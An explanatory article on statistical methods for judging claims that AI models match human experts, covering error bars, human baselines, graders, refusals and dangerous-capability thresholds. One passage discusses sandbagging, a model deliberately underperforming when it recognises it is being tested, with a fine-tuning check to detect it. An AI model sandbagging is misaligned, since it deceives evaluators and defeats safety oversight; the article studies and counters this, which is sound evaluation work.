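| Standard error of the gap | 6.9 points | 9.5 points |
| Non-inferiority p-value | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Bayes factor for equal accuracy | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Bayes factor for a negligible gap | 16 | 9 |
| Bayes factor for "not meaningfully worse" | 32 | 10 |
| Probability that the model is not meaningfully worse | 0.98 | 0.94 |

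The Bayes factor for "not meaningfully worse" falls the most because it depends on how much of the posterior lies below −10 points. The wider posterior roughly triples that share, from 2% to 6%, so an evaluator who ignored the differences between experts would report a Bayes factor about three times too large.

This correction doesn't apply if the claim is only about these five people. The standard error is then about 6.8 points, and the p-value is still 0.02. But few readers would take "expert level" to mean the level of five particular specialists.

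More questions can't make up for having too few experts. If the five people answered unlimited questions, the standard error of their average would still be 6.7 points, because a different five might score higher or lower. Spreading the same 100 answers over 20 experts, with five questions each, would reduce the standard error of the gap to about 7.5 points, and the model would again pass the non-inferiority test (p = 0.03).

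The same calculation gives a minimum number of experts. If the model and the experts actually perform equally well, the standard error of the gap has to be about 4 points for the model to have an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test. With a standard deviation of 15 points between experts, this requires at least 14 experts, even if they and the model answer an unlimited number of questions.

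### Questions that come in groups

Questions can be related, just as answers from one expert can. A reading test may ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for such tests.

The clustered standard error starts from the ordinary standard error. For each pair of questions in the same group, the calculation multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average and adds the result to the variance. These products are mostly positive if the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, so the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays about the same.

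Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. The number of questions per group doesn't determine the effect of grouping, so an evaluator has to measure it.

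These mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct values would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

Clustered standard errors need many groups to work well. If each of the five invented experts is a group, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 7.3 points for their average instead of 8.2, because the formula has no correction for a small number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that, with little data, neither ordinary nor clustered confidence intervals contained the true accuracy as often as they should.

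Their simulations also covered independent questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The failure is most obvious when scores are close to 0 or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

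For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a flat prior or the Wilson interval, a classical method that works better in small samples. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. They also point out that Bayesian methods extend more easily to grouped questions.

### What repeated runs can add

Evaluators can easily run a model on the same test many times and mistake the repeated answers for independent evidence, an error called pseudo-replication. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions ten times and gets 620 of the 1,000 answers right. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for a single run. The smaller figure would be correct only if the model had the same chance of success on every question.

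Miller separates two kinds of variation. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_q+\frac{V_r}{K}\right)}$$

Here $V_q$ measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and $V_r$ measures how much its answers to the same question vary between runs. Running the model again reduces only the part that depends on $V_r$.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on different questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $V_q$ is 1/12 and $V_r$ is 1/6. Two runs reduce the variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and more runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. With 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5.0 points for one run to 3.2 points for ten. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points.

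Repetition may help even less on long practical tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, analysed several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with up to ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed them all. Ten attempts at such a task provide hardly more information than one, so the 1,650 results from running a model ten times on all 165 tasks are much closer to 165 independent results than to 1,650.

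Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between questions and between runs of the same question. NIST describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which models scored about 83% on average. One set had word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models' answers to the table problems were more consistent across repeated runs, but their success varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic test, and extra questions for the table test.

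Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested equivalence with only three runs. They asked whether encouraging models to reason for longer would help them solve puzzles that require many exact steps. Encouragement raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points in the four models they tested for equivalence, and all four passed TOST with a margin of 5 points.

The test used only three averages per condition, one from each run, even though there were 5,000 puzzles for each model and condition. The models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, was zero, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in the servers and hardware. If the runs had been identical, the standard error would have been zero, and any observed gap below 5 points would have passed TOST, even with only ten puzzles.

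Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the three runs are not independent samples and call the equivalence "suggestive". A better test would compare the two conditions puzzle by puzzle, but they did not keep the records linking each puzzle's results across conditions.

The conclusion is probably still right. GPT-4o scored 28.3% without encouragement and 29.1% with it. If each score came from 1,000 separate puzzles, the upper end of the 90% interval for the improvement would be about 4.1 points, still inside the margin. The number of puzzles supports the claim much better than the three runs do.

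### Giving the model and the experts the same questions

In the invented dataset, the model and the experts answered different questions, so one side may have had easier questions. A paired design gives both sides the same questions. Singh used this design to reduce the number of questions needed to test compressed models.

Pairing and repeated runs work well together for comparing two models. Wang calculates the smallest statistically significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. It is 11 points with one run each and no pairing, 8 points with pairing alone or averaging many runs alone, and between 2 and 4 points with both. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, and averaging then removes most of the remaining variation.

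The gain is likely to be smaller with experts, who may find different questions hard than models do. Wang suggests that the results are so regular because language models learn from similar data by similar methods. NIST reports that the question writers' difficulty labels for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. This evidence is limited because the writers may have misjudged how hard the questions were for people.

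Averaging over repeated attempts is also less useful for experts than for models. An evaluator can get ten fresh attempts at the same question from a model, but a virologist would remember having already answered it.

Pairing also does not remove the differences between experts. Suppose the five invented experts had answered the same 100 questions as the model, and only one side was right on 20% of them. If the experts were equally good, pairing would reduce the standard error of the gap from 6.9 to 4.5 points. If their true accuracies differed by 15 points, pairing would reduce it only from 9.5 to 7.9 points.

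A paired analysis requires the result on every question, not just two average scores, so *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, takes a table of results for individual questions as input. For a human baseline, the table should also record which expert gave each answer.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates several levels of variation together, such as each expert's accuracy and the spread in accuracy among experts in general. It assumes that the experts are different but related, so data on four experts help to estimate the accuracy of a fifth, an effect called partial pooling.

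In the invented example, the weakest expert got 7 out of 20 right, or 35%. Some of that low score is probably bad luck, so a hierarchical model would estimate this person's true accuracy at about 43%, nearer the group's average of 58%. It would also lower the strongest expert's 80% to about 73%. Scores based on fewer questions move further toward the average, so an expert who got both of only two questions right would have an estimated accuracy of about 65% rather than 100%.

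Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, but only because the reasoning tests happened to contain more questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subjects, with an interval that includes both.

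A human baseline can have the same imbalance. If one expert answered 60 questions and four others answered 10 each, the overall percentage correct would mostly reflect that expert's accuracy. A hierarchical model would give the other four more influence and produce a wider interval.

The method still depends on its priors, especially when there are few groups. Luettgau and colleagues used a prior for the spread between subjects equivalent to only 2 or 3 percentage points near the middle of the scale, but their two subjects were 37 points apart. The mismatch did little harm to the estimate for each subject, because each estimate came from more than 1,000 questions.

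The same prior would be a serious problem for five experts with 20 answers each. It would raise the weakest expert's estimate from 35% to about 57% and attribute nearly all the differences between experts to luck. The standard error would fall back towards the original 6.9 points. An evaluator with few experts should therefore show how the result changes under a wider prior.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models' performance as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is harder to defend because it has no equivalence margin and makes equivalence easier to claim when one model has less data.

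In the invented dataset, the model's interval runs from 52% to 71% and the experts' from 48% to 67% if their answers are independent. The intervals overlap only partly, so the result is inconclusive under the rule. If the evaluator had collected only 20 expert answers, 12 of them right, the experts' interval would widen to about 39% to 79%. The model's interval would then fit inside it, and the two would count as equivalent under the rule. A hierarchical model can give a good posterior for the gap between the model and the experts, but the evaluator should still compare that posterior with a margin.

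### SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, with at least ten runs. The model scored 52.0% ± 0.3%. SecureBio does not define the ± 0.3, but its size rules out some possible meanings.

The usual standard error for 322 questions at this accuracy is 2.8 points. Wrongly counting ten runs as 3,220 independent answers would still give a standard error of 0.9 points. A value of 0.3 therefore probably describes how much the average score varied between runs. Wang criticises other evaluations for measuring noise only by that variation, because every run contains the same questions.

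The ± 0.3 also suggests that the model was very consistent. If it is the standard error of ten run averages, individual runs typically differed from the average by about 1 point, which is possible only if the model nearly always got the same questions right in every run. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the choice of questions, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is about 2.6 points. If the ± 0.3 is instead the standard deviation between runs, that standard error is about 2.8 points.

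Either way, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on questions of this kind runs from roughly 47% to 57%. It would be wider if some of the questions were closely related. The ± 0.3 is useful for predicting the result if SecureBio repeated the same test, but it greatly understates the uncertainty about the model's virology knowledge in general.

The error from sampling questions is larger on shorter tests. The model scored 53.2% ± 0.6% on World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about rare specialist knowledge, but question sampling could add a standard error of up to 5.1 percentage points.

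This extra uncertainty matters most when scores are close. An error of 5 points would not remove a lead as large as o3's over expert virologists in Justen's study, but it could change the order of two models a few points apart if the claim is about virology questions in general.

### How many experts the model would beat

SecureBio also reports that the model was in the "100th percentile" of experts on all four of its question-and-answer tests. This percentile compares the model only with the experts who took each test. The share of all similar experts that the model would beat may be much lower.

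Suppose the model beats a share $q$ of all such experts. If an evaluator recruits $m$ of them at random, the model beats all $m$ with probability $q^m$. If it does, the 95% lower bound on $q$ is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is $0.05^{1/m}$.

| Experts recruited, all beaten by the model | 95% lower bound on the share it beats |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
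| 299 | 99% |

A model that beats all five experts in a sample could therefore still lose to almost half of the experts in the field. SecureBio does not report how many experts took each test, so a reader can't tell which row applies. The bound also assumes a random sample of experts, and people who agree to take a biosecurity test may not be typical.

The experts' scores are also uncertain. SecureBio notes that it often gave experts only some of the questions. On a short test, an expert can score above or below their true accuracy by chance. High scores from lucky experts make it harder for a model to beat everyone, while the model may appear to beat an unlucky expert who is actually better. Scoring the model on the same questions each expert answered would at least prevent differences in question difficulty from deciding the result.

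In an extreme example from World Class Biology, the main text says that the model outperformed every expert who took the test, but a figure caption mentions an exception, who had answered only two questions. If the comparison used the model's overall score of 53.2%, this person must have got both right. An expert with a true accuracy of 30% would do that 9% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 70%, well above the model's, would fail to do it 51% of the time.

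Two answers are too few to show whether this expert is better than the model, which is a good reason to leave the expert out. But the evaluator should set a minimum number of questions in advance and apply it to every expert, including those who scored below the model. Removing only the experts who beat the model would guarantee that it ranks at the 100th percentile. With 20 experts, losing to one of them would lower the model's lower bound from 86% to 78%.

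When a model beats some experts and loses to others, the share of experts it beats is also highly uncertain. In the invented dataset, the model scores 62%, higher than three of the five experts. Even if those scores were exact, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 15% to 95%.

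## When the test is sound and the comparison is not

More experts and more questions make an estimate more precise, but they can't correct an unfair comparison. Suppose the five invented experts worked under a tight time limit and would have scored 68% without it. Without the limit, the model's 4-point lead would become a 6-point deficit. With 10,000 answers a side under the same time limit, the 95% interval would extend only about 1.4 points in each direction, but its centre would still be wrong by 10 points. No p-value or Bayes factor would reveal the problem, because both are calculated only from the scores.

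### How the experts took the test

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on measurement theory and AI evaluation and drew from it recommendations for designing, running and reporting the human baselines used in these comparisons. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines.

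They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. These are separate problems, since a study may have chosen and paid its experts well without reporting it. But a reader who doesn't know how the experts worked can't tell whether their scores might be too high or too low.

The same condition can push a human score in either direction.

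| Condition | What lowers the human score | What raises it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an expert | Students or generalists count | Only leading researchers count | Set the required experience in advance |
| Pay and effort | Low pay and no reward for right answers | A large prize for the best score | Pay for the time, with a modest bonus for accuracy |
| Time | Less than the work normally takes | Far more than the job would allow | Set a realistic limit and record the time spent |
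| Tools | No access to the usual references | Access to another language model | Allow the usual tools and record their use |
| Field | Questions outside the person's speciality | Questions that the experts pick themselves | Assign questions by speciality |

Experienced specialists and long sessions are expensive, so studies tend to err in ways that lower the human score and make the model look better.

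The choice of questions alone can reverse a result. Suppose half of the 100 questions in the invented example fell within the experts' own specialities, and the experts got 35 of those 50 right but only 23 of the other 50. Their overall score is still 58%, so the model's 62% beats it, but the model is 8 points below the 70% they scored in their own fields. A laboratory choosing between the model and a suitable specialist needs to compare the model with the 70%.

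*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations, uses a more careful baseline. Its professionals needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. They wrote tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product for each one, so they stayed within their fields. If anything, this favours them, because the person who writes a request already knows what a good response should contain.

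The model and the experts can be tested under different conditions, depending on the claim. A test of whether a model could replace a specialist should give the specialist the time and tools of a normal working day. If the claim is that both know the same facts, neither should be able to look anything up. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to describe the experts' testing conditions and any differences from the model's.

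### What the model could have scored

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, sometimes by far more than any reasonable margin. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with a setup called a Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

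A few instructions in the prompt can also change the result of a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work and view its finished files as images, and its win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Without these instructions, GPT-5 had lost some comparisons because it didn't inspect its own output.

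Evaluators should develop prompts on separate practice questions, because tuning them on the test questions would make the model look better than it is. They should also report the computing budget. A company that sells a model as equal to experts should also test it with the settings customers will get.

A model may do less work than it could. On a version of GDPval adapted by Artificial Analysis (2026), an AI testing company, GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. This difference is a reason to retest Astra with instructions to continue for longer, though it doesn't prove that the shorter effort caused the lower rating.

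Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect. A model could do this only if it recognised that it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such recognition than its predecessor and did slightly worse on one group of biology tests. He raises sandbagging as a worry, but neither observation shows that it happened. To check for it, evaluators can briefly train a copy of the model on similar questions. If its score jumps, the model probably had the ability already.

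Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model saw the test questions during training, it may remember the answers, which makes it look more able than it is. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions in the invented dataset had leaked and the model got all 10 right. Its score on the other 90 would be 52 correct, or 57.8%, and its lead over the experts would disappear.

The best remedy is to use questions written after the model was trained. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, an internal cybersecurity test that uses recent software vulnerabilities. An evaluator who has to use published questions can at least compare the model's scores on old and new ones. GDPval now needs this check because OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for 220 of its tasks in 2025.

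### Questions that the model refused

Many models refuse questions that seem dangerous, and evaluators sometimes leave those questions out of the model's score. Suppose a model and a group of experts are given the same 100 questions. The model refuses 20 and gets 56 of the other 80 right. The experts get 52 of those 80 right, but only 6 of the 20 the model refused.

| Questions scored | Model | Experts | Gap |
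|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for the model, 100 for the experts | 70% | 58% | +12 points |
| The same 80 for both | 70% | 65% | +5 points |
| All 100 for both, with refusals counted as wrong | 56% | 58% | −2 points |

The 12-point lead comes from comparing scores on different question sets. The refused questions were hard, so dropping them only for the model gives it an easier test than the experts took. If it had refused easy questions, the comparison would be biased against it.

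Scoring both sides on only the 80 questions the model answered is fair, but it leaves out the questions that seemed most dangerous. Counting refusals as wrong measures what a customer gets, not what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Across all 100 questions, the model's score without refusals could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, or from 2 points behind the experts to 18 points ahead. A developer can narrow this range by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

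Unequal question sets also appear in published comparisons. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The different task sets could explain the whole lead only if Astra scored about 69 points higher on those nine tasks than on the test overall. That is unlikely, so Astra would probably still lead if both models were scored on the same tasks, though the exact margin is uncertain.

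Safety filters can change which model ranks first. The research firm SemiAnalysis used the GDPx benchmark to test models on long tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Without the three fields where safety filters intervened, Astra comes first, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026).

### Ceilings, answer keys and graders

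Questions that are too easy shrink the measured gap between the model and the experts. Suppose both get every question right on half of a test, and the model is 16 points behind on the other half. The overall gap is 8 points, so with enough data the model would pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Questions that are too hard have the same effect. Every model scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks, which doesn't show that they are equally good at legal work. Evaluators can avoid both problems by trying out questions beforehand and keeping a range of difficulty.

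Errors in the answer key usually hide differences too, because the better test-taker loses credit for correct answers. These errors can be common. SemiAnalysis's quality screen flagged nearly half the tasks in one popular coding benchmark as broken, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Specialists should check the key without knowing who gave which answer. If they review only the questions where the model was marked wrong, their corrections can raise its score but never lower it.

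Essays, plans and other long answers have no simple answer key, so evaluators often use a language model to grade them. Suppose the grader rejects 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A model that is right 62% of the time would then score about 53%. If experts are right 58% of the time and people grade their answers accurately, the model would appear to be almost 5 points behind the experts instead of 4 points ahead.

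Using the same grader for both sides removes that bias but creates another. If the grader's error rates are the same on both sets of answers, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. A model 14 points behind the experts would appear to be 9.8 points behind, just inside the 10-point margin.

A grader's overall agreement with people doesn't reveal such biases. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% at which the experts agreed with each other. The grader could still favour the model in most of the cases where it disagreed with the experts.

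*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust a test to account for grader error. The method tests whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit $\alpha$, rather than comparing the model with experts.

1. People mark a small sample of answers, and the automated grader marks the same sample. This gives estimates of $t$, the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and $f$, the share of right answers that it rejects.
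2. The grader marks a much larger set of $n$ answers on its own.
3. The evaluator converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the failures that the grader would report, $\alpha' = f + (t-f)\alpha$.
4. The evaluator lowers that limit to allow for chance, both in the large set and in the estimates of $t$ and $f$. For a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit, the new limit is

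$$c=\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2\,t(1-t)}{n_w}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2f(1-f)}{n_r}}$$

Here $n_w$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the sample that people marked. The model passes if the share of its answers that the grader rejects is less than $c$.

If we treat the invented experts' 58% accuracy as exact, the non-inferiority test becomes a test of this kind. The model's accuracy has to be above 48%, so its failure rate has to be below 52%. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers and people mark 100, of which 40 are wrong. With the error rates above, $\alpha'$ is 56.4% and $c$ is about 50.1%. The grader would reject about 46.6% of the answers from a model with 62% accuracy, which is below $c$, so the model would usually pass.

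This grader would still not be worth using, because the model would pass about 82% of the time, compared with about 88% if the evaluator used only the 100 answers that people marked. Marking more answers automatically barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of the grader's error rates. A grader that rejected 95% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones would raise the pass rate to about 99%. Feng and colleagues give a formula for deciding when a grader is good enough to improve the test.

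The method treats the human marks as correct and handles only pass-or-fail grading. In a comparison with experts, the evaluator would also have to estimate the grader's error rates on the experts' answers, since the grader may be more lenient towards one style of writing.

### Equal averages with different mistakes

An average score can hide important differences even when the grading is accurate, because it gives every mistake the same weight. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost to professionals mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't follow instructions fully. A customer can fix a badly formatted table much more easily than a report that answers the wrong question.

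Results can also vary widely within a test. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result in the first GDPval tests, but its win rate was 14% on plain-text tasks and 48% on PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Part of that gap may reflect differences between occupations, since different jobs produce different kinds of file.

Evaluators should report results by type of task and set a separate limit for serious mistakes. That limit needs its own sample size. If a model gave dangerous advice in 5 of 100 answers and the experts never did, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.06).

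### "Wins or ties"

In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without being told which is which. The main measure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Suppose a model wins 20%, ties 30% and loses 50%. Its developer could accurately say that it "matches or beats experts half the time", even though the experts match or beat the model 80% of the time.

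A statistical test on the wrong measure would not help. If a model wins 20 of 100 comparisons with experts, ties 30 and loses 50, a test of whether its win-or-tie rate differs from 50% would give a p-value of 1. A test that excludes the ties and compares the 20 wins with the 50 losses gives a p-value below 0.001 in favour of the experts.

If $r$ is the share of ties, a model that wins as often as it loses has a win-or-tie rate of $(1+r)/2$. With 30% ties, parity is therefore 65%. A later GDPval poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues nevertheless describes models above a "50% parity line" as matching or exceeding expert quality. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would avoid this problem.

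Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate in 2025 was 47.6%. It therefore lost 52.4% of comparisons, which is more than it won even if there were no ties. The top model on the poster reached about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The GPT-5.5 result is much stronger evidence. The model lost only 15.1% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless at least 69.8% were ties. OpenAI's announcement doesn't separate wins from ties, but that would be a very high share of ties.

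GPT-5.5's figure appears to be OpenAI's latest direct comparison of a model with professionals. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval. That gain doesn't show how either model compares with people.

Disagreement between graders also makes a weak model look closer to the experts. If there were no ties and every grader had the same chance of picking the better work, 71% agreement would mean each was right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was worse on every task would still win about 18% of comparisons. Using the majority view of several graders on each task would reduce this effect.

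The graders may also have guessed which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes named itself. Such guesses could bias the result in either direction, depending on what the graders think of AI. Evaluators can ask graders to guess the source of each piece, then check whether the results differ when the guess is correct.

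GDPval also supplies all the necessary context in the prompt, whereas professionals often have to find it themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a model performed worse when they gave it less context. A high win-or-tie rate on GDPval is therefore much stronger evidence about well-specified tasks than about a whole job.

### From equal scores to equal ability

People often want to draw a broader conclusion from a score, namely that the model has the same underlying ability as the experts. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, explains why this step is uncertain. The probability of a score under a hypothesis about ability, $H$, also depends on other influences on performance, such as the format of the prompt or similarities between the test and the training data. An evaluator therefore has to average over those influences:

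$$P(\text{score}\mid H)=\sum_a P(\text{score}\mid H,a)\,P(a\mid H)$$

Each $a$ is one possible combination of these influences. Researchers know a good deal about attention, motivation, memory and strategies in people. They know much less about the equivalents in language models, so several explanations may predict the same score.

Suppose one hypothesis is that the model has the experts' skill, which would give scores as close to theirs as the observed ones 80% of the time. The other is that the model lacks the skill but has learned patterns from similar questions. Its scores would then be equally close 80% of the time if the test resembled those questions, and 5% of the time if it did not. If there is a 75% chance that the test resembles them, the probability of scores this close under the second hypothesis is about 61%.

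The Bayes factor in favour of the experts' skill is 0.80/0.61, or about 1.3. This is very weak evidence, even if a separate test gives a Bayes factor of 50 in favour of equal scores. More questions of the same kind would strengthen the evidence that the scores are equal, but would not help explain why they are equal.

Better controls can help. If new questions reduced the chance of a resemblance from 75% to 10%, the probability that a model without the skill would produce such close scores would fall to 12.5%. The Bayes factor would rise to 6.4, and someone who started at even odds would put the probability that the model has the skill at about 86%. The evaluator could also change the wording, add irrelevant details or test the same skill in an unfamiliar setting. Each change is useful if the competing explanations predict different results.

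Psychologists already work this way with babies and animals, who can't explain how they solve a problem. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* collects principles from that research for testing AI systems. The abstract of a conference talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, suggests that neglecting such methods may partly explain why systems that beat people on benchmarks still struggle with real tasks that need the same abilities.

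The ICML paper argues that studying a model's internal computations can distinguish hypotheses that studying its behaviour cannot. This could show whether a model uses the same method as experts, but a model that uses a different method may still be competent. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against dismissing a strategy just because it differs from the human one. They also point out that factors unrelated to competence can lower a model's score, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks an ability.

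How a model produces its answers matters more for some claims than for others. A laboratory that wants correct answers to a known type of question may not need to know this, as long as the test questions represent the ones it will ask. If it plans to use the model on unfamiliar problems, it needs evidence that the ability behind the score will carry over to them.

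## Judging and reporting expert-level claims about dangerous capabilities

A safety team often has to choose safeguards before it can settle these doubts, so it needs a rule for acting on a probability. Suppose releasing an expert-level model with weak safeguards does nine times as much harm as restricting a weaker model unnecessarily. If the probability that the model is expert-level is $q$, the expected harm is $9q$ with weak safeguards and $1-q$ with strict ones. These are equal when $q$ is 10%, so the team should use strict safeguards at any higher probability.

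Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to decide when a company should release a model. If a missed danger is $L$ times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above $1/(1+L)$. The table applies this to the invented experts, who got 58 of 100 questions right. It uses flat priors and counts a model as expert-level if its accuracy is no more than 10 points below theirs.

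| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Take precautions above | Highest model score that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 47 out of 100 |
| 9 times | 10% | 38 |
| 19 times | 5% | 36 |
| 99 times | 1% | 31 |

The classical test for "meaningfully worse" also required a score of 36 or lower, so with these priors, its conventional 0.05 threshold suits a team that considers a missed danger about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

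The rule also resolves the case of a model with 50 correct answers, where the classical tests were inconclusive. The model has about a 62% probability of being expert-level, which is high enough to call for precautions in every row of the table.

The cost ratio is hard to estimate and, like the margin, can be biased by self-interest. A company bears most of the cost of a false alarm through lost sales, while other people suffer most of the harm from a missed danger.

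### Which probability to report

The invented model with 62 correct answers had a probability of about 0.98 of being no more than 10 points below the experts, but a probability of 0.79 of being equivalent to them.

Reporting only the second figure would be misleading, because it would suggest a 21% chance that the model falls short of the experts. The chance that it is meaningfully worse is only 2%, and the other 19% is the chance that it is more than 10 points better.

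Both figures are far above 10%, so the choice between them would not affect this decision, but it would affect the decision for the stronger model that got 90 questions right. That model's lead is so large that its probability of equivalence is less than 0.1%, so a team that compared this probability with the 10% threshold would give the more capable model the weaker safeguards.

These probabilities all concern accuracy on a pool of questions, which is only a proxy for the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that the capability thresholds in safety policies can be fairly abstract. Evaluators can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, but they can't observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with its help.

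Precautions may still be justified despite this doubt. If the team thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the test measures a skill that would help an attacker, the combined probability is 0.98 × 0.25, or about 25%, still well above 10%.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Evaluators often want to establish that a model cannot do something dangerous. If it fails every one of $n$ independent attempts, its true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

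$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about 3%. Kaur applies this "rule of three" to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gave no harmful answers could still have a true rate of harmful answers as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

A model with a low success rate can still give a correct answer to someone who tries repeatedly and can recognise one. If the model succeeds 3% of the time, 100 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

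A model's failure on every attempt also reveals little about how it compares with specialists if they usually fail the task too. After 20 failed attempts, the upper bound on the model's success rate is about 14%. Specialists who succeed 10% of the time would fail all 20 attempts in about 12% of studies, so the result hardly distinguishes the model from them.

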